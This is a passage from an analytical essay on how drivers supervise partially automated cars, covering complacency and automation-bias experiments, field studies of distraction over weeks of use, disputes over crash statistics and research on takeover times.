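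For the car, that means looking for a *q* that still holds when people drive the design based on it. Suppose the company still wants the harm rate of one per 500,000 hours that it forecast in the table. It measures *q* at 0.5 after release, so it cuts λ to one per 250,000 hours. If *q* then rises to 0.8, λ has to come down to one per 400,000. The company never has to cut λ below one per 500,000 hours, because at that rate the car meets the target with no help from the driver.

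An estimate can match behavior and still predict an unacceptable rate of harm. For the car with one failure per 10,000 hours and an accurate *q* of 0.5, the correct forecast is one harmful event per 20,000 hours, which may be far too many. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly distinguish a model that is consistent with the data it produces from a model that performs best. Their basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same response, whereas drivers may take months to settle into new habits.

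### Testing the assumptions after release

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep checking their assumptions once a product is in use. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), they must define indicators, test the safety case against fleet data and take countermeasures when an indicator crosses its limit. The paper raises the question of how to know whether the chosen indicators cover the whole safety case. If every sensor had an indicator but the driver had none, part of the safety case would go unmonitored.

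A poor indicator can be worse than none. Test programs for automated cars often report disengagements, in which control passes to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues argue against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, because drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequence. The λ*q* model adds another reason. If drivers take over only when they rescue the car, the disengagement rate is λ(1 − *q*), which falls as drivers miss more failures. In the example where λ fell tenfold and *q* rose to 0.3, disengagements drop by a factor of 14 while harm rises by half.

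Better indicators would directly track the assumption about how the operator behaves. A manufacturer could record how long owners take to respond to takeover requests and compare response times by months of ownership. For systems in which a person approves a machine's decisions, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If an operator who used to reject one proposal in 20 now approves everything, the machine may have improved, or the operator may have stopped reading the proposals.

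Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Leveson describes how the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal drifted toward its 1984 disaster. Managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the disaster had found many safety devices inoperable or inadequate, but the company did not make sure they were fixed. A carmaker could decide before launch what it will do if, say, more than 5% of owners take longer than four seconds to respond to a takeover request. It might lower the speed at which the system operates or issue the request earlier.

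Leveson would object to much of the arithmetic above. She thinks nobody can quantify human error in the supervision of complex automated systems, and that many errors aren't random events to which a probability applies. This is a serious objection to trusting any particular value of *q*, but it is less damaging to the conclusion that a fixed *q* is unsafe to assume, which needs only the direction of the change and its rough size. Strigini and colleagues address a similar objection, that human adaptation makes such models useless and only realistic trials will do. They reply that the trials may be infeasible, and that a model lets an analyst use what is known about how people adapt.

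Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. But a bare "*q* = 0.02" doesn't show that the figure came from new drivers in a car that failed every 100 hours. If the safety argument also records the failure rate and how long the drivers had owned the car, a reviewer can see when the fleet has moved beyond the conditions of the measurement.

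## Why do people behave differently once they trust a machine?

Drivers who have come to trust a car may follow the vehicle ahead more closely, or they may keep their usual distance but stop checking whether the car has detected a queue ahead. Both are forms of behavioral adaptation, which is any change in how people act in response to a system, whether or not its designers intended it. Following more closely is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel better protected. Complacency is checking an automated system too little, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Either can raise *q*, the chance that the human fails to prevent harm once the automation has failed.

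### Spending the safety margin

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety regulation had not reduced highway deaths, because drivers had offset nearly all of the protection by driving more dangerously. He reasoned that a seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so drivers have less reason to avoid driving fast. Some of the added danger falls on pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect.

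Suppose a device would cut deaths by a share *r* if nobody changed their behavior, but changes in drivers' behavior cancel a fraction *c* of that benefit. The actual cut is then *r*(1 − *c*). The Flemish research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) asks whether airbags that reduce the risk of injury in a crash by 25% would also reduce the fatality rate by 25%. By this formula, the cut would be 25% if *c* were 0 and 12.5% if *c* were 0.5, and the airbags would increase deaths if *c* were above 1. Peltzman claims, in effect, that *c* is close to 1.

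In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a Canadian professor, proposed a more general theory called risk homeostasis. Wilde thought people have a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from risky and safe behavior. If a device makes driving safer without changing the target, drivers take more risks until they reach it again. Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. The traffic fatality rate fell markedly for about 18 months and then returned to its earlier trend, as if people had driven carefully only while the roads felt dangerous.

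Researchers in Munich tested the theory on anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how they randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The brakes had shown clear advantages in earlier tests, but the cabs that had them crashed about as often as the others, or slightly more. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

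Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the better brakes. But the missing benefit could have causes other than risk-taking. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found an increase in accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that something about the design kept these drivers from benefiting, and that physical strength might play a part. American crash data for wet roads suggest that anti-lock brakes make a car about 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because it stops sooner.

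Direct observations of driving also conflict. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely on the way to an airport, though they drove no faster. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lent people instrumented cars for two months, with the anti-lock brakes working for only one of those months, and found no significant difference in how they drove. Taxi drivers may gain more from following closely than NHTSA's participants did, and a month may be too short for drivers to learn what the brakes can do.

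Peltzman's original analysis has not held up well. Critics who reexamined the data found numerous errors, and the model failed to predict fatality rates even for the years before regulation. When Newfoundland enforced a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, but Newfoundland drivers did not become more aggressive than drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. They also slowed down on expressways. Later research has found risk compensation in many settings, but it generally offsets less than half of the direct benefit.

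So *c* is usually below 0.5, but it varies with the device. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid includes an index, devised by Hedlund in 2000, for judging how much compensation to expect. Two conditions seem especially important. People have to notice the protection, and they have to gain something by being less careful because of it. A stronger door beam meets neither condition, because nobody feels it and it doesn't save anyone time. Automated steering meets both, because the driver can watch the wheel turn and can use the spare attention for a phone.

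### Missing what the gauges show

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people operated a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while the automation monitored the system gauges for malfunctions.

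*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail in a report on 24 adults. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

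The automation always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some participants and always caught 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every 10 minutes. After the fourth block, participants with alternating reliability detected more than 80% of the malfunctions the automation missed, while the detection rate stayed low for those with constant reliability. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) gives a detection rate of over 70% for people in the 1993 study who watched the gauges without automation. In the 1992 report, the automation shut down completely for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the alternating-reliability group.

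People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. The 1992 report attributes this to a mindset that forms when people first encounter a device and strengthens each time it behaves the same way. The finding may not generalize, because other researchers have found that people detect more failures when automation is less reliable. If constancy does matter, production cars are a concern, because their owners see almost perfect performance on trip after trip, which is much closer to the constant condition than to the alternating one.

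The effect also depended on participants having other tasks. When they had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable.

### Where the attention goes

One explanation for missed failures is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Some researchers think constant monitoring is so demanding that it uses up a limited supply of attention. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, participants who watched for hazards detected fewer of them as time passed, and they reported high workload and stress. But if watching alone exhausted people, the participants who had only gauges to watch should have suffered as well, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

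Mind wandering is another possible explanation. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered around obstacles. It chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters on one day and in 5 of 67 on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been. The share of answers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Participants trusted the autopilot more on the day it made fewer errors, but their minds did not wander significantly more that day.

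That result contradicted the experimenters' hypothesis that reliability would cause complacency and therefore mind wandering. The sample was small, and the "safe" autopilot still made mistakes. Participants also had to acknowledge every maneuver in both conditions, so the better autopilot didn't leave them with much less to do. Idle time may matter more than reliability. A 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites an experiment in which pilots' minds wandered more under higher automation when they had no interaction with the system.

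Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) varied idle time directly in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged changes that came 8 to 92 seconds apart. They responded more slowly after longer waits, with a fitted difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest, but their accuracy did not clearly fall. Longer waits also went with fewer eye movements and longer fixations, whereas more time on task went with more frequent and longer blinks. This suggests that disengagement and falling vigilance are separate processes, though twelve participants are too few to settle it.

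A third explanation is that inattention is a sensible choice. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention toward the tasks people still do by hand, and notes that this may be rational when the automation is reliable. Let *k* be the burden of a check in effort and neglected work, *p* the probability that it catches a failure, and *L* the loss that catching the failure would prevent. The check is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than *k*. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, *p* falls about a hundredfold, and many checks that used to be worthwhile no longer are.

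This account fits the gauge experiment best, because people give up little by watching when they have nothing else to do. It also shows how sensible individual choices can lead to a bad result, since drivers have to estimate *p* from their own uneventful trips and other people may bear much of *L*.

### How much checking is enough?

If checking less can be rational, a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Suppose the best use of an operator's attention is to glance at a gauge once a minute, and a failure shows on it for only 10 seconds. An operator who follows that schedule perfectly will still miss about five failures in six. Merritt and colleagues find it somewhat circular to infer complacency from errors alone, since complacency is supposed to cause the errors. Some researchers therefore want to compare how often an operator checks with an optimal rate.

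The operator's *q* matters to a safety argument whether or not the operator is to blame, but the remedy depends on whether they are. Training might help operators who check too little. If operators already check as often as they reasonably can, the designers have to change the task, for instance by making failures easier to notice or by giving the operator less to do at the same time.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how thoroughly people checked automated diagnoses. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, three groups received a diagnosis from a computerised aid, while a fourth worked without one. The experimenters had identified the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, and the simulation logged which ones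 participants opened. When the aid worked correctly, participants made on average 93.5% of the necessary checks.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen of the 42 people who had an aid accepted it, while 13 of the 14 people without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favor a machine's advice over other available information. Acting on wrong advice is called a commission error.

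Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas those who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Five of the 11 people who followed wrong advice had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five couldn't report them correctly, so counting the readings they opened would have overstated how carefully they checked. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low.

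The aid was still useful on average. Participants with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of faults when its advice was right, compared with about 91% for the group without it. If 43% of people accept wrong advice, people do better with the aid than without it as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. But a safety argument that relies on a human fallback depends on the cases where the aid is wrong, and in those cases participants with the aid did much worse than those without it.

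### When automation does more of the work

Researchers describe automation by its degree, which rises as a machine moves from gathering information to analyzing it, recommending a decision and finally acting, or as it does more of the work at any of these stages. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others. It found that a higher degree of automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when they had to take over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

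In a study described by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for pilots. One showed where ice was forming on the aircraft, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid than without one when the aid was accurate, but worse decisions when it was wrong. The decline was greater with the aid that gave recommendations.

Other results fit less well. In the life-support experiment, an aid that also carried out the repair steps helped people most in routine work, where they confirmed a correct diagnosis in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aids. When all the aids were withdrawn, that group kept oxygen within limits slightly less well than at the start, while the others improved. But people were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis from this aid than from the others. In an earlier experiment on a similar task,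 Lorenz and colleagues found that people took over better after using the most automated aid, apparently because they spent more time cross-checking it. That aid gave them a fixed interval in which to veto its plan, so the extra time may explain the result.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, as well as criticism of the lumberjack model. In their own study, 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. The automation moved aircraft apart by itself for half the students, while for the rest it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same altitude and left everything else to the student. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts they caught after the automation missed them, but they did not catch significantly fewer. Their workload was not significantly lower either.

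The evidence suggests that more automation will worsen some measures of operator performance, but not necessarily all of them. A test that recorded only whether people eventually intervened would have found no significant difference between Griffiths and colleagues' two groups. But a delay in intervening could cause a crash when a driver has only a few seconds to respond.

### How trust rises and falls

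The second life-support experiment tracked trust as it developed. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, explains the idea behind the experiment as two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust, so people check less. If nothing goes wrong, the effort they save encourages them to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

The experimenters gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, and it gave all of them one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust rose at first, then fell sharply after the final failure to slightly below its starting level. Among those who saw an early failure, trust dropped immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

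Their checking did not follow the same course. People who had met an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap persisted for the whole two hours even as trust recovered. They also made fewer errors when the aid failed at the end:

| | Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
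| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

This is encouraging for training that includes staged failures. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey in which failures during training also made people less complacent. A warning seems a weak substitute, because the experimenters had told all 88 participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

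How long the benefit lasts is much less certain. The overall difference is based on 11 errors. Both errors in the group with an earlier failure came after the longer run of correct diagnoses, which could be because the benefit was fading or could be chance. The table also does not support the idea that complacency keeps growing with success, since people without an early failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5.

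Lower trust isn't always safer, either. In the air traffic control study, participants' odds of catching a missed conflict rose by a factor of 1.36 for each point their trust rose above their own average on a 10-point scale, and fell by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point of workload. The study did not replicate an earlier finding by Griffiths and colleagues that rising trust slowed people down. Trust may help when it reflects a better understanding of what the automation can do. If so, training should teach people when to trust a machine, and a staged failure that resembles the real ones may do that better than a general reminder to be careful.

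### The work left to people

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must now monitor the machine, which is tiring, and step in when something unusual happens, despite no longer practicing the work every day. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though they do less of the work.

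The car at the roadworks fits this argument well because it has taken over the ordinary driving that would have kept its driver alert and in practice.

Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that whether people lose skill depends on which tasks they keep. After two hours with an aid, participants diagnosed faults by hand as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Only the group whose aid had also controlled the oxygen level did worse at controlling it themselves. Manzey and colleagues caution that such effects usually develop over months or years, so an experiment lasting hours may underestimate them.

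## How do drivers' habits change over weeks and months of use?

Researchers can watch habits form by lending people a car, filming them for several weeks and comparing early trips with later ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has done this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers in a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers.

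Over the weeks, the volunteers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone while using Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were about as attentive as in manual driving, or more so. SlashGear's *Turns Out, We Can't Be Trusted To Use High-Tech Car Assistance Tech* quotes Ian Reagan, the lead author, as saying that drivers who were used to the automated steering were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

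### Three groups in the same cars

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed those ten drivers as group A and added groups B and C, who drove the same two Volvos around Boston between 2017 and 2019. Analysts coded video from motorway-type roads and counted drivers as distracted when they were handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. Each cell below gives the figure for the first two weeks, then the last two.

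| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6 → 1.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 | 18.0 → 7.9 |
| Time distracted, manual driving | 12.1% → 16.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 15.2% → 18.7% |
| Time distracted, Pilot Assist | 5.7% → 18.8% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel, Pilot Assist | 0.5% → 6.2% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

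In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Both groups were at first less distracted with the system than without it, presumably because they were wary of it. Group A ended up close to its manual driving level, while group B ended up well above its own. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice its manual level, and that share barely changed.

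The groups also adapted differently. Drivers in group A took their hands off the wheel more, but those in group B almost never did. Group B used phones and screens less in the second half, and its increase came from activities such as eating and grooming.

These figures come from very little driving. Group B's ten members used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes between them in the second half, so the 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. Group A's hands-off driving in the same period totaled less than four minutes, in roughly 20 episodes. The group's odds of hands-off driving were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 88. People who disliked the system may also have stopped using it, leaving more relaxed drivers in the later figures. Reagan and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the difference.

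Group C differed from the other groups in several ways, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, making the steering cut out less often and the hands-on warnings more insistent. The researchers had also emphasized the system's benefits more when training this group, and Group C drove much more. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that long exposure to roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction.

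The hours in the table support that idea. During the first two weeks, drivers in group C averaged two hours of Pilot Assist use in the analyzed footage, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If habits depend on hours of use rather than days of ownership, group C may have passed through its cautious stage within a few days. A manufacturer that tested only drivers like those in groups A and B, and only for their first two weeks, would have underestimated their later distraction by a factor of more than three.

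### Eyes off the road

A larger body of research compares manual and automated driving but does not track how habits develop. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants. To combine different measures, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

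Vasta and Biondi's firmest result is that drivers looked at the road less with partial automation, by about 0.51 standard deviations. They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null ones. Mental workload did not differ significantly, which counts against the idea that supervising a car is less work than driving it.

Engagement in secondary tasks, such as texting, rose by 0.28 standard deviations overall. But the increase was 0.76 in simulators, based on only three samples, and 0.11 on real roads, which was not statistically significant. There were also signs of publication bias. The pooled evidence that drivers look away more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do more secondary tasks.

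Averages can hide drivers' longest glances away from the road, which matter most. Vasta and Biondi summarize a study by Noble and others, who followed 19 drivers for up to a year. When automation was on, the drivers looked away more often and for more time in total, and their longest glance was longer, but their average glance length did not change. Gaspar and Carney found that ten drivers spent no more time on average looking away with automation, but their longest periods of looking away came when it was on.

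Drivers may give more attention to other tasks as they gain experience with automation. Dunn and others found that 30 drivers followed for at least a year did more visual and manual secondary tasks with automation on, whereas a sample of 120 showed no difference. The larger sample appears to be that of NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, which lent ten cars to 120 people for four weeks. Longer experience could explain the contrast, though the two samples probably differed in other ways. In two of the other road studies that Vasta and Biondi review, drivers with previous experience of automation also gave more attention to other tasks while using it.

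In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues observed 30 people over six to eight weeks, telling them which mode to use on some drives and letting them choose on others. Drivers did secondary tasks equally often in the two assigned modes, and less often when they could choose. Results from experiments that require people to use automation may therefore not reflect how distracted drivers are when they can choose.

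### Choosing when to look away

Cooper and colleagues' result fits the idea that drivers may look away mainly when the road is quiet and pay attention when it gets difficult, which Vasta and Biondi call self-regulation. For example, a driver might silence the radio before a tricky maneuver or pick up a phone at a red light. If so, distraction can rise a great deal while *q*, the chance of no rescue, rises much less.

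Suppose that 90% of driving time is easy and 10% is demanding. A new owner is distracted for 6% of both. Six months later the owner is distracted for 24% of the easy time and still 6% of the demanding time, so total distraction has risen 3.7-fold. The effect on safety depends on when the automation fails:

| Share of failures that come at easy moments | Failures that meet a distracted driver, before → after | Increase |
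|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% → 7.8% | 1.3-fold |
| 50% | 6% → 15% | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 6% → 22.2% | 3.7-fold |

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether drivers can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, whose answers support both sides. Many said they switched the system off in bad weather, on unusual roads or when they expected it to mishandle a situation. People gain this useful knowledge by using the car. But the users also described sudden braking for no visible reason, and the system switching itself off at moments they could not explain.

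The researchers recruited enthusiasts through online forums, and 91% were men, so the interviews cannot show how common any habit is. In earlier work from the same interviews, Nordhoff and others found that users might drive hands-free, trick the steering-wheel sensor or fall asleep. Falling asleep is hard to describe as choosing an easy moment to pay less attention, since a sleeping driver can't notice when driving gets harder.

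Drivers can also be wrong about whether the automation is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* recounts the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years. He wrongly assumed it was on, bent down for his phone and veered into oncoming traffic. He said that at 20 miles an hour on autopilot he had "zero worries."

Reagan and colleagues accept part of the reassuring account. They say a distracting task should be safer with automated steering and speed control than without, other things being equal, although nobody has yet demonstrated this. They also cite research showing that drivers tend to look away when they see no threat, but that a longer look away gives a threat more time to appear. The percentage of time distracted is therefore a poor substitute for *q* in a safety argument. Data on how long drivers look away, and what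 the car encounters while they do, would be more useful.

### Do crash rates change?

Crash records should show whether the assistance outweighs the distraction, and they are encouraging for systems that intervene only in an emergency. The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. It found that automatic emergency braking led to 57% fewer injury crashes in which the car hit the one ahead, and lane-keeping assistance led to 14% fewer in which a single vehicle left the road.

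Partial automation has no comparable record. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied Nissan Rogues and BMWs in 17 US states. On motorway-type roads, Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. The difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Something else, such as better headlights or more careful buyers, therefore probably made these cars safer. In the BMWs, adding partial automation to lane-departure prevention did not significantly change lane-departure crashes.

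*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* also found no evidence of a difference in relevant crashes between Cadillacs with GM's Level 2 system and matched cars without it. These studies show neither the safety gain that some manufacturers advertise nor the rise in crashes that the attention research might suggest.

Recent claims of a large safety benefit come mainly from Tesla. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites the company's figures of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with supervised Full Self-Driving on, versus about 0.7 million for a US benchmark. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average car in that benchmark is more than 12 years old and that many of the cars lack modern safety features. Electrek reports that 10 of the 11 researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing.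 Gadget Review's *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*, also citing Reuters, says that mismatched crash categories inflated the advantage about threefold.

Tesla also compares the system with manually driven Teslas, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. This comparison avoids some differences in vehicles and crash recording, but it does not by itself remove the effect of where people choose to use the system.

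Differences in where drivers use automation can greatly distort crash comparisons. According to Cicchino, interstate highways carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of crashes, so the crash rate per mile was about three times as high on other roads. Suppose automation has no effect on safety, and there is one crash per million miles on highways and three on other roads. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on highways but only 30% of their manual miles, the automated rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles and the manual rate is 2.4, so the system appears to halve the crash rate even though it prevents no crashes. Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found a similar effect in Tesla's earlier figures, where the crash rate was 43% lower with its Autopilot system but only 10% lower after adjustment for road type.

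Unequal reporting adds to the difficulty. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation, but a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes. In one set of reports in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), 96% of those that came from such transmissions involved Teslas and no serious injury. Reporting thresholds also matter. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged that only 22% of the Level 4 crashes reported under the federal rule were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for someone to report to the police. Comparing all of them with police records of human drivers' crashes would make the automated cars look much worse than they are.

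The most basic gap is in data on exposure, the number of miles people drive with the system on. Cicchino knew which cars had partial automation but not when their owners used it. General Motors data that she cites show that 28% of cars with Super Cruise never had it turned on, while in the rest it was on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available, or roughly 29% across all the cars. Even if the system halved the crash rate whenever it was on, the whole fleet's crash rate on those roads would fall by only about 14%.

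Cicchino's BMW estimate shows how easily a study could miss an effect of that size. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more, so the lack of a significant difference is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or some harm. Studies that record when owners use the system could narrow the range. General Motors' researchers have scheduled one with 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year, according to an SAE International presentation.

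## How long do drivers need to take back control?

The roadworks proof assumed that a driver starts braking within four seconds of the takeover request. Experimenters have timed thousands of people taking over, mostly in simulators, and the average driver is faster than that. A safety argument also depends on how many drivers take much longer, and on whether drivers are in control when they first act.

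A driver who has been reading has to notice the takeover request, look up, put the book down and move hands and feet back to the controls while working out what to do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes similar stages. Many studies stop timing once the driver has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way.

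### Acting before being in control

The stages do not always come in that order. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, participants pressed a key to take over a simulated car. Without an earlier monitoring request, about 18% to 26% of them pressed it before looking up, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring the road. With one, the share was below 3%.

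A driver who looks up at the road may still not notice a hazard. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that people often miss things in plain sight. At junctions, for example, drivers sometimes look toward an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the first action and the return of control separately. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and after pressing the takeover button they needed another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The total of about seven seconds is the entire time budget in many experiments. Reaction times ranged from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds, but the time to regain control ranged from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds, so a test that ended when the driver pressed the button would have missed most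 of the differences between takeovers.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some participants pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

On real roads, too, the risk of a collision can rise after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data from 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to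 collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

Most of these drivers may not have been close to crashing. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a vehicle that holds its speed, and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. Steady braking at 1.7 m/s² is just enough to avoid a crash, but the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes harder than 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes steadily at 2 m/s² will therefore avoid a crash, even though the time to collision falls further before it recovers. Still, the margin for error often shrinks after takeover time has ended, so a short takeover time is weak evidence of a safe takeover.

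### What the averages show

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and these averaged 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed. In one study, people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds.

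Comparing conditions within the same study gives a better idea of what slows drivers down. The last three rows are each based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
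| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |

Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment.

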